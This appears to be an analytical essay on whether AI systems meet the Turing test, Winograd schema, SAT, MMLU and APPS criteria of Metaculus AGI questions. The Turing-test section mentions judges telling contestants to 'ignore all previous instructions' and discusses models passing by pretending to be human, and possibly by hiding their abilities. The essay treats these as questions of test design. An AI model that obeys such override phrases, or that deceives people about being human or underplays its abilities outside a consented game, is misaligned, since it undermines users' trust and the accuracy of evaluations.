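The best evidence on recent language models comes from three-party tests run by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In each game, one participant acted as the judge and exchanged messages with another participant and an AI system on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the human. The participants played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

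The researchers gave some models a "persona" prompt, with instructions to act like a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others got a plainer prompt with instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human. The plainer prompt also included useful background such as recent news. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human.

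| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. The ELIZA result suggests that the judges weren't guessing at random, since they would then have picked ELIZA half the time as well.

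The prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score. The test again measured a whole system, since the researchers had first tried five prompts and seven models to find the combinations that worked best. Jones and Bergen reply that any AI system needs instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. This seems right for deciding whether some system can pass. But the need for the prompt also means that GPT-4.5 could not work out for itself how to seem human, even when told that this was the goal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen draws the same distinction between being able to appear humanlike and knowing how to.

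The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask about things a fellow student would know, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students 69% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025) released the five-minute results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* fourteen months before the journal published the full study, which is presumably why Mollick's tally of March 2026 could credit GPT-4.5 with this criterion. As recently as 2023, a forecaster had called the Turing test the hardest of the weak question's four criteria in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail.

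### What happened when they had fifteen

To address the possible objection that five minutes is too short, the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59.3% of its 150 games, LLaMa in 55.6% and ELIZA in 16.8%. Both language models passed again, though GPT-5's lead over its human rivals was only marginally significant.

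Tripling the time from five minutes to fifteen seems to have helped the judges a little at most. LLaMa, which had the same persona in both experiments, fell from 65% to 56% among Prolific workers. The drop is in the expected direction, but with about 150 games in each experiment, it could be chance. Comparing GPT-5's 59% with GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers is less fair, because the model changed as well as the time.

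For the weak question, this is strong evidence that a language model can pass a text-only test at the silver medal's 50% mark. A committee that insisted on 25 minutes and experienced judges could still disagree, but only if it believed that the last ten minutes make a large difference.

The five-minute result does not settle the strong question. Traders on *AGI When?*, a market that requires tests of two hours or more, disagreed about what the result meant for their market. One thought that AI either could already pass the full test or would very soon. Another pointed out that the judges had done worse than chance, and thought they were poor judges. Both have a point. The judges were so easy to fool that the experiment did not find the limit of what the models could do.

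The judges' behaviour supports the sceptic. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best tended to type nonsense or use known tricks for derailing language models, such as telling the contestant to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. Perhaps these tricks work, or perhaps the people who think of them are better judges anyway. Judges who are AI experts would presumably try them within a minute.

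The conversations also contained evidence that the judges missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave various AI systems 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair had a human contestant. The original judges had been right in 54.6% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text from statistical patterns in the wording, was right 89.4% of the time, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 77.9%. Claude's accuracy dropped to 59.0% when the contestant had a persona, but GPTZero's stayed about the same. The newer language models may have had an advantage, because their training data could include text written by the older models they were judging.

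This raises the question of whether judges in a two-hour test may use software. A judge who pastes every answer into a detector might catch a machine that no unaided person could. The rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet arguably forbid this, since they define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, including an external computer. Under the strong question, whoever designs the test decides whether to allow it.

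Longer tests with better judges would settle much of this, but none seem to have been run with recent models. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, expert judges, payment for accuracy and practice with feedback as future work. Di Maio and colleagues had people and language models talk in groups of four and then all judge one another, but the conversations lasted only three minutes. Long tests are expensive. One trial under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules takes 24 hours of interviews and a session needs at least three, whereas an online experiment can collect hundreds of short games fairly cheaply.

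More time does not necessarily favour the judges. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between the length of a conversation and how easy it was to classify. A longer conversation gives a machine more chances to contradict itself, but also more time to build up a convincing character. Their data came only from five-minute games, though, so it cannot show what would happen in the second hour.

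### A single pass can be luck

The strong question accepts a single successful demonstration. It therefore matters how often a machine that judges can usually spot would pass anyway.

Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of identifying the machine, and the machine passes if it fools at least two of them. If the judges' verdicts are independent, the chance that it fools all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and the chance that it fools exactly two is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 18.9%. So the machine passes about 22% of the time, even though each judge usually identifies it. If the three judges were always right or wrong together, it would pass 30% of the time.

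Repetition makes this worse, because five teams that each held one such test would have about a 70% chance of producing at least one pass, and the pass is the result that would make the news. The rule that a test must be "well-designed" lets Metaculus staff reject a lucky result, but only if they hear about the failures or consider three judges too few. If passing required a majority of fifteen judges, the same machine would pass only about 5% of the time.

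Small panels are also unfair to good machines. If three judges cannot tell a machine from a person and have to guess, the machine will still fool fewer than two of them about half the time.

The Kurzweil–Kapor rules reduce the problem by requiring at least three trials in a session, but they do not specify how to combine the results. Counting only the judges' verdicts and not the ranking, the machine in the example has about a 52% chance of passing at least one of three trials, a 12% chance of passing at least two and a 1% chance of passing all three. The committee would have to choose among these standards before seeing the results, or the losing side would have good reason to complain.

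GPT-4.5's 73% comes from 254 games with the persona prompt, far too many for luck to explain the result. The five-minute chats are friendly, but their results are statistically solid. A single two-hour test with a few expert judges would be much more demanding, but its result would be much noisier.

### Humanlikeness, deception and ability

A more basic objection is that a contestant wins by seeming human, which may have little to do with how capable it is. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and Jones as calling it "a game about lying for the models".

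Their data offer plenty of support for this. Judges most often cited the contestant's writing style, such as a typo, or how well the conversation flowed to explain their choice. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Judges also picked ELIZA about as often as GPT-4o, though GPT-4o is far more capable. Some chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

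So a system could fail because it is too capable. If a judge asks for the product of two ten-digit numbers, an immediate correct answer would reveal that the contestant is a machine, so the system would have to pretend to find the problem hard. A system might also fail because it is honest. In 19% of the five-minute games, the judge asked directly whether the contestant was human, and a system that always answers truthfully would lose those games regardless of its other abilities.

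The point about honesty is the weaker of the two. Everyone in a Turing test knows that one contestant is a machine pretending to be a person, so the pretending is closer to acting than to fraud. A developer could train a model to be truthful with its users and still let it play a game with consenting judges. If the developer refused, it could still make the "confident credible statement" that Metaculus accepts in place of a demonstration. People might reasonably doubt a claim that nobody had tested, though.

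The point about hiding ability is harder to answer. Defenders of the test reply that a judge can ask about anything. Turing thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and in two hours a judge could ask a contestant to explain a joke, find the flaw in an argument, learn the rules of an invented game, describe a photograph or resolve a few Winograd schemas. A machine that did all of this would have to be capable of most of what people can do in conversation. On this view the test will rarely pass an incapable system, though it may fail some capable ones.

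Jones and Bergen add that superficial tricks can make a machine lose a three-party test but cannot make it win, because it must seem more human than a real person who is also trying. This argument is less convincing because the people in their experiment had no instructions on how to seem human, while the model had a prompt that the researchers had selected because it worked. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. Barnett's test addresses this problem by using human contestants who are experts in what judges look for.

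Whether the defenders are right depends on what the judges ask. The reply describes what an open-ended conversation could test, but the judges in the five-minute games mostly didn't test it. Passing one of those games is good evidence that a model can write like a young person online, but weak evidence about anything else. Passing two hours of questioning by experts would be much better evidence of general ability, because the experts would have the time and the instructions to look for things the machine cannot do.

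But the test also becomes a worse measure as machines improve. A judge can only catch a machine with a question that people and the machine answer differently. While machines are weak, most of these questions test something people can do and machines cannot, so a machine has to become more capable to do better on the test. Once a machine can do nearly everything a person can do in a chat, the questions that still tell them apart are mostly about what the machine does too well, or about the details of a life it has not lived. If developers have no reason to hide these differences, the strong question's Turing test could go unpassed for years after machines have every ability it was meant to check.

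## Winograd schemas and the 90% pass mark

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that refers to something different when one word changes. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase "because it's too big", so "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about how objects fit inside each other. A computer can mark a test made of such sentences, and the weak question sets a pass mark of 90%. It is hard to say whether a suitable system has met this criterion, even though it should be the easiest of the four to check.

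### What makes a good schema

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a sentence about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared (or advocated) violence. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, set three rules for a schema:

- People should find it easy, ideally so easy that they don't notice the ambiguity. If Frank was pleased when Bill said that "he" had won, either man could be the winner, so the sentence fails.
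- The meanings of the individual words should not settle the answer. If some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, "they" can only be the women.
- It should be "Google-proof", so that statistics about which words occur together do not reveal the answer. A racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast breaks this rule, because racecars and speed go together in text. A delivery truck would be acceptable.

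The test uses one version of each schema, chosen at random. A program that always picks the object mentioned first will be right for one version and wrong for the other, so it should average 50%. Any other strategy that ignores the changed word should also average 50%.

Levesque and colleagues offered the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test. They agreed with Turing that a test should be based on behaviour and that typed English was enough. But they disliked that the machine has to pretend to be a person. They also objected that it can avoid hard questions with jokes and small talk, and that two judges may disagree about the same transcript. A schema has only two possible answers, so a program can't evade the question, and a person can finish 50 of them in about 25 minutes. The designers wanted a passing program to score close to 100%, as they expected people to do, so the weak question's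 90% is more lenient than they intended.

### How the challenge fell

Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas in a month, at about three an hour. The standard test set contains 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports how programs performed. At the only contest, in 2016, six programs tried 60 related pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. In May 2019 a program scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and that November another scored 90.1%.

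The 2019 programs were language models that researchers had fine-tuned on pronoun problems. The November model, RoBERTa, had trained on about 40,000 of these. It scored 90.1%, with 246 correct answers, and one more error would have put it below 90%. Human scores on all or part of the same set range from 86.5% to 96.5%, depending on the study.

GPT-3 scored 88.3% on Winograd schemas in 2020 without fine-tuning, below the 90% pass mark. It scored only 77.7% on WinoGrande, the harder set that the weak question gives as its example. Mollick's tally of March 2026 was therefore too generous in crediting GPT-3 with meeting this criterion.

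Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the challenge's three designers, co-wrote the 2022 review. It concludes that the challenge succeeded in being easy for people and easy to mark, but failed as a test of commonsense reasoning. This was partly because word associations give away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences, as when a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing. The set also covers little of what people know. Only one schema involves reasoning about what someone else believes, for example, and hardly any draw on crafts or farming.

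The review also cites experiments by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who changed the training and scoring to remove several advantages. Existing models then scored significantly lower. Other researchers found that models that had chosen the right answer often could not identify the correct explanation for it. Most of this evidence is about fine-tuned models from around 2020, so it is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

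Kocijan and colleagues attribute the failure to the designers' assumption that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what "it" means, because people do. Some of the designers' colleagues had doubted this from the start. In 2011 the researcher Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the program that scored 72.5%.

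### How WinoGrande filters its questions

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to repair the challenge by making it larger and removing the shortcuts. They paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences, each built around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which kept the topics varied. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 passed.

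The researchers then applied a filtering algorithm called AfLite, which works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard them. Use the model to convert each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the embedding, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions.
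3. Let each classifier predict the answers to the questions it did not train on. Score every question by the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 75%.
5. Repeat until a round removes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 are left.

If most of these simple classifiers get a question right, some regular pattern probably gives the answer away. For example, AfLite removed a sentence in which William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. An unflattering word goes with the unflattering description, and a model can learn this without knowing anything about climbing. (The embeddings may also reflect things RoBERTa really understood, in which case the filter threw out some good questions too.)

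Only 12,282 questions passed the filter: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,767 for the official test. The researchers put the rejected questions back into the training set, which brought WinoGrande to about 44,000 questions, most of which the filter had removed.

The filtering worked at first. Even after training on all the available questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test set, while people scored 94.0%. The human score is based on the majority answer of three workers, so one person alone might do worse. When the weak question opened in January 2020, 90% was a demanding target.

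But the filter often removed one version of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the surviving questions had no partner, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. On these questions, a fixed rule is no longer guaranteed to average 50%.

### Has any system passed 90%?

A system passed 90% on the official test set within about a year. Morgenstern's commentary *Technical Perspective* reports that UNICORN, a model from the same research group, reached 91.28% on the official leaderboard, or about 1,613 correct answers, where 1,591 are enough to pass. The model's paper, *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), gives 86.6% for WinoGrande because it uses a different measure, which combines results from training sets of several sizes.

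Fine-tuning on WinoGrande seems to have been enough for a larger model to pass 90%. *UnifiedQA* (2020) reports a score of 90.2% for T5, an ordinary fine-tuned language model. The highest score, 96.1%, comes from *ST-MoE* (2022), but it is on the validation set.

| System | Year | Score | Questions | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 79.1% | Official test | Yes |
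| UNICORN | 2021 | 91.28% | Official test | Yes |
| ST-MoE-32B | 2022 | 96.1% | Validation | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 87.5% | Unclear | No, five examples in the prompt |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 88.5% | Unclear | No, five examples in the prompt |

None of the three fine-tuned models in the table comes close to meeting the unified-system clause. General-purpose models are better candidates, but their known scores are just below 90%. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 88.5%. Developers seem to have largely lost interest in the benchmark since then. GPT-4 was still first in May 2026 on LLM Stats' *Winogrande*, a leaderboard of 21 models.

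The leading models of 2026 could very likely beat GPT-4 by 2.5 points, but there is no longer an official way to check. The answers to the test questions are private, which limits contamination, and Ai2, which ran the leaderboard, announced that it would archive the leaderboard in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions. Somebody could still answer all 1,767 questions by hand and use those answers as a key. Otherwise, a committee would have to rely on the public validation set or its own judgement.

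An earlier Metaculus question on this benchmark, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* challenge, drew 77 forecasters, whose median forecast was 88.7%. It resolved as "Ambiguous", presumably because nobody held another contest after 2016.

### What happens when the wording changes

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could still answer WinoGrande questions after they were reworded. WinoGrande replaces the pronoun with a blank, and the model chooses which of two names or objects belongs there. The researchers rewrote the validation sentences so that the blank came at the end. They generated new versions with five language models, chose the best and corrected 433 of them by hand.

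Every model tested did worse on the reworded sentences. LLaMA 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest LLaMA 2 model fell from 69% to 58%. If the models had understood the situations, the rewording should have made little difference.

Memorisation explains little of this. The public training data of an earlier LLaMA model contained 22 of the validation questions, mostly because academic papers had quoted them as examples. The model did not do significantly better on those, although 22 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect. The results for Pythia, a family of models, are more convincing because its training data contained none of the questions. Its largest version scored 63% on the original wording and 52% on the new one. The researchers also labelled 100 questions from the private test set themselves, and LLaMA 2 70B dropped from 79% to 70% when these were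 reworded.

On a sample of the original Winograd schemas, the same model's score fell much further, from 88% to 66%. Memorisation may well be part of the reason for this drop, since those schemas are all over the web.

A change in the scoring method could also account for some of the drop. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities the model gave the words that followed. With the blank at the end, no words follow, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, and they acknowledge that this could matter. Some of the new sentences may also be poor, since only 85 of a sample of 100 were accepted by all three annotators.

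Scores for Google's Gemma 2 27B suggest that the test set-up matters a great deal. Google reported 83.7% on WinoGrande, but Gevers and colleagues measured 66% on the original validation sentences. That gap of nearly 18 points is larger than the ten points the model lost when they reworded the sentences. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published results from the same test for the leading models of 2026.

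### What faulty questions do to a pass mark

While rewriting the sentences, Gevers and colleagues discarded 82 of the 1,267 validation questions as faulty, some because they were ungrammatical and others because they were not Google-proof. Kocijan and colleagues give examples of faulty questions from the same dataset. One says that a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths are square, which the sentence has already stated. Another, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard to understand.

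Faulty questions can make a pass mark harder or easier to reach. A system needs 1,141 correct answers to score 90% on the validation set. If the 82 faulty questions are so confusing that the system can only guess, it will get about 41 of them right and must answer 92.8% of the sound questions correctly. If the answer key is wrong on all 82, a system that always gives the sensible answer will get none of them right and need 96.3% on the rest. If the faults give away the answers and the system gets all 82 right, it needs only 89.4% on the rest.

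These differences are about as large as the gap between GPT-4's score and the pass mark. If GPT-4's 87.5% comes from the validation set, it needed about 32 more correct answers to pass, well under half the number of faulty questions. A score within a few points of 90% is therefore weak evidence of whether a system meets the standard.

### What could "robust" mean?

The weak question requires a "robust version" of the challenge but doesn't define "robust". In early 2020 the term presumably meant a set filtered against shortcuts, as WinoGrande is. But WinoGrande's filter, AfLite, could only remove patterns that showed up in RoBERTa's embeddings, and larger models soon passed 90% anyway. Sakaguchi and colleagues expected something like this and argued that benchmarks should keep changing as models improve.

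"Robust" could also mean that a model's answers survive small changes to the sentences. In *EvoGrad*, Sun and Emami (2024) built a set that people and software keep altering. They report a model's accuracy and its "error depth", a measure of how many changes it withstands before making a mistake. Human annotators averaged 95.2% and 92.8% on two versions of the set, so 90% would be a reasonable pass mark there too. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) uses a more drastic change, translation, to test whether success in English carries over to another language.

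A stricter scoring rule could give credit only when a system answers both versions of a schema correctly, which would reduce the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. A model that was right 90% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would then score 81%. Most of WinoGrande's filtered questions cannot be scored this way because the other version is no longer in the set.

A committee would have to choose among these meanings, and a system that scores 92% on the standard WinoGrande questions might pass under one and fail under another.

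### A bad proxy or a goal achieved?

The 2012 paper supports both answers. Levesque and colleagues thought that a program would need explicit knowledge and reasoning to pass, but they wrote that if statistical approaches worked better, "so be it". They claimed only that a program that passed would very probably be showing behaviour that counts as thinking in people. By that standard, the machines achieved the goal, and objecting to their methods now looks like changing the test after they passed it. But Levesque and colleagues also warned that systems using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, do not conform to the spirit of the test.

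In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued against the proxy, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow type of sentence and make no progress on understanding language. Models did beat the challenge quickly, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands of similar sentences fits his description of a trick quite well. But learning from large amounts of ordinary text was more than a trick, because it also made models better at many other language tasks. GPT-3 came within two points of 90% on the original set with no fine-tuning, although its training data probably included some of the sentences.

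RoBERTa's high score predicted very little about its other abilities, since the model could not hold a conversation. The same score would be better evidence of broad ability in a general-purpose model, but the weak question does not limit how systems are trained for this criterion. If it excluded systems fine-tuned on Winograd-style sentences, UNICORN's result would not count, and the known WinoGrande score closest to the 90% pass mark would be Claude 3 Opus's 88.5%.

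## Exam and coding scores as thresholds

Three of the remaining criteria are scores on written tests. The weak question requires a good score in SAT mathematics. The strong question requires high scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and on the coding benchmark APPS. Nobody seems to have run any of these tests under the exact conditions in the questions, though the criteria should be easy to settle because an answer key or a program can mark each test. For several years, the MMLU criterion also included a minimum score that even a system with perfect knowledge would almost certainly have missed.

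### SAT mathematics from page images

The SAT's mathematics section covers algebra, data analysis and a little geometry, and its scores run from 200 to 800. A system that scores about 600, the weak question's pass mark, is better at school mathematics than most applicants but well short of the best.

The system also has to work from pictures of the pages, so it must find the questions and read the graphs and diagrams before it can start on the mathematics. This was a substantial extra demand in January 2020, when the best-known language models accepted only text.

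Mollick's tally counted GPT-4, released in March 2023, as meeting this criterion. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* adds that OpenAI's documentation reports SAT scores "near or above" the threshold. Later results on harder problems leave little doubt that AI can do the mathematics. In *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, Barnett (2021) asked forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a dataset of school competition problems. The best score was 94.8%, though it doesn't measure the ability to read an image of a page.

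Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* asked about the same exam, with a deadline of 2025. When the question closed, 394 forecasters gave a 70% chance, but it still awaited a formal ruling.

### The limit of ten past exams

The weak question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. This limit was presumably a response to researchers beating benchmarks at the time by fine-tuning models on thousands of similar items. A program trained on every past exam might remember answers, or learn that a certain kind of diagram usually goes with a certain kind of solution. A handful of exams, roughly what a diligent student works through, is enough to learn the layout and instructions, but the system would have to learn the mathematics from somewhere else.

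The limit made sense when developers chose their training data by hand. Models trained on much of the web may well exceed it, and developers rarely publish a full list of their training data. A developer who wanted to comply could search the data for known exam papers, but would then have to decide whether a forum thread about one question counts as part of an exam. Unless someone checks GPT-4's training data in this way, its score doesn't strictly meet the criterion.

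The usual remedy is to use an exam written after the model was trained. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader pointed out that any AI trained after an olympiad could have the questions and answers in its training data, so the model should be older than the exam. The SAT criterion rules this out because it specifies an exam from about 2015 to 2020, and every model worth testing is newer. Even a new exam would not make a web-trained model eligible, since the clause covers all the exams in its training data, not just the one it takes.

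The clause still applies. Removing it would make the criterion much easier to judge, because a committee could give a current model an old exam and mark the answers. GPT-4 would then have a good claim to have passed in 2023, but a high score could come partly from memorization. A new, unpublished exam would preserve most of the clause's value without anyone having to audit a training set.

### MMLU and its two averages

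MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions and is scored by the share of answers that match the key, so random guessing gets about 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. It estimates that experts would score 89.8%, based on the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam where that was known and an educated guess where it wasn't. The strong question's 90% average is therefore about what a panel of excellent specialists would get if each took only the exams in their own field.

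Models approached that level faster than forecasters expected. The best score was 67.5% in June 2022, which Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* describes as significantly outside the range that commissioned forecasters had predicted. A separate Metaculus question about MMLU, isinlor's *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), resolved with the date 20 June 2025. This is the closest thing to an official finding that a model has reached a high standard on the test, but whoever judges the strong question doesn't have to follow it.

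The strong question also has no rule about training on the test, so a developer could fine-tune on the MMLU dataset and still meet the question's exam criterion. The forecasts on the best MMLU score, by contrast, excluded any model specifically trained on MMLU data.

"Mean accuracy across all tasks" is ambiguous. It most naturally means the average of the 57 subject scores, but a developer might pool all the questions instead, which would give more weight to subjects with more questions. Professional law has 1,534 questions, while several subjects have only 100. A model that scores 75% in professional law and 91% in every other subject would pass with an average of 90.7% over subjects but fail with 89.3% over questions.

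### A mark that perfect knowledge would miss

The strong question used to require at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. Manifold's copy of the criteria includes this minimum, but Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as of 15 March 2026, shows only the average.

The minimum was meant to stop a high average from hiding weak subjects. Without it, a system could score 95% in 53 subjects, guess at random in the other four and still average 90.1%. But the minimum relied on the answer key being right in every subject.

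For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. They called the resulting set MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some of these are copying mistakes. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

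Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. A system that knows all of virology could still score more than 43%, because it may work out what the examiner meant when the wording is unclear, although it always loses the mark if it gives the true answer and the key is wrong. The table shows how many marks such a system would get. The middle column of marks assumes that the system guesses among four options when a question is unclear or has no right answer, and that questions with several right answers have two.

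| Type of question | Number | Marks with the worst luck | Marks on average | Marks with the best luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No right answer among the options | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Several right answers | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unclear question or options | 16 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 43 | 50 | 67 |

A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score 67%, eight points below the old minimum. To reach 75%, a system would have to give the key's wrong answer to at least eight of the 33 wrongly keyed questions. It would most likely do that by having memorised the key, so a pass in virology would have been better evidence of contamination than of knowledge.

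Strictly, this applies only to the sample, and the full virology test has 166 questions. A perfect system could score 75% on the full test only if no more than eight of the 66 unchecked questions had wrong answer keys. At the sample's error rate, one would expect about 22.

Real models' scores are consistent with this. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions. All ten would have failed the criterion in a subject they knew well. College chemistry came close to having the same problem. The answer key is wrong for 21 of its 100 questions, so even someone with perfect knowledge could score no more than 79%.

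The 90% average is much less vulnerable to flawed questions than the 75% minimum. Gema and colleagues estimate that only 1.42% of MMLU questions have a wrong key, so a perfect system could also lose a few marks on questions with other flaws and still pass comfortably. A system that lost every flawed question would need 96.2% on the sound ones, which is demanding but possible. Whatever its reason for dropping the 75% minimum, Metaculus removed the one part of the exam criterion that no honest demonstration was likely to meet.

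Gema and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, which might mean that they had seen the answers. This evidence is weak because only three of the 31 flawed questions in the two samples have a wrong key. Another 20 have several right answers, and a capable model will often match the key on those without having seen it.

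### APPS at interview level

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) collected 10,000 programming problems from public websites and set aside half for testing. "Interview level" problems are about as hard as the questions in a technical job interview, which often involve searching a tree or a graph. The test set has 3,000 of these problems, so a system needs to solve 2,700 to reach a 90% threshold.

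The marking program runs each solution on a set of test cases, 21 per problem on average. Under "strict accuracy", the measure the strong question uses, a solution counts only if it passes all of them. In 2021, the best of the four models on interview problems passed 9.1% of the test cases but fully solved only 0.7% of the problems.

Progress was slow at first. At the end of 2023, *Magicoder*, a paper on small open models, reported a best score of 11.7%, or 21 of 180 interview problems drawn from the full test set. On the easier introductory problems, the best score was 7.08% in one year and 54.5% in a later year, according to how Metaculus settled its forecasting questions. Nobody seems to have published a score of 90% on the interview problems.

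That is probably because developers lost interest in the benchmark, as they did with WinoGrande. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the final of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. APPS puts problems from contests of this kind in its hardest category, above interview level. The ICPC result would not count towards the criterion, though, because the strong question requires a single system and one attempt per problem. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, the experimental model chose which to submit, and the hardest problem took nine submissions.

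A score of exactly 90% would be hard to interpret in any case, because the tests pass some wrong programs and fail some correct ones. About a third of the test problems, 1,655 of 5,000, have only two or three test cases. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 18 programs by one model that had passed tests this small, and nine were wrong. They report an error rate under 1% because they divide by all the problems of that type that the model had not truly solved, nearly all of which it had failed outright. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) calls the benchmark's false positive rate high. A stronger model's mistakes are likely to be subtler, so tests with few cases may miss more of them.

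Correct programs can also fail the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) notes that models often find a correct solution that runs too slowly to pass. Failing such a program is fair because efficiency is part of the task, but failing one because of a faulty test would not be. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that no test rejects correct work, because so many people use the websites the problems come from. If tests rejected correct work on more than 300 of the interview problems, or one in ten, no programmer could reach 90%. OpenAI's audit of a newer coding benchmark found about three in ten of its tasks broken.

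### What a good score predicts

Suppose a person and a model both get 90% on a medical licensing exam. The person can almost certainly also hold a conversation, remember yesterday's patients, learn the routines of a new hospital and notice problems that no textbook covers. The exam doesn't test these abilities because nearly every candidate has them, and examiners only need to measure where candidates differ.

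Students don't have the time or memory to memorise the answer to every question that might come up, so the practical way to pass is to understand the subject, which also helps with problems the exam left out. A model may have been trained on the textbook, the past papers and thousands of worked solutions, yet keep no memory from one conversation to the next. Its score shows that it can answer questions of that kind, but separate evidence is needed to show that it has the other abilities people with that score usually have.

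*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argues that it is hard to compare people and machines like for like. ChatGPT would score well above the human average on an IQ test, but language models are good at written tests. IBM's Deep Blue played grandmaster-level chess in the 1990s but could do nothing else.

The comparison with Deep Blue is unfair, though, because chess is one task, while a system that does well in MMLU's 57 subjects has at least shown breadth. Matuschak's case for calling GPT-4 a weak AGI rests on the same kind of breadth. If a system can do almost every short intellectual task, there is little a sceptic can call untested except tasks of a different kind.

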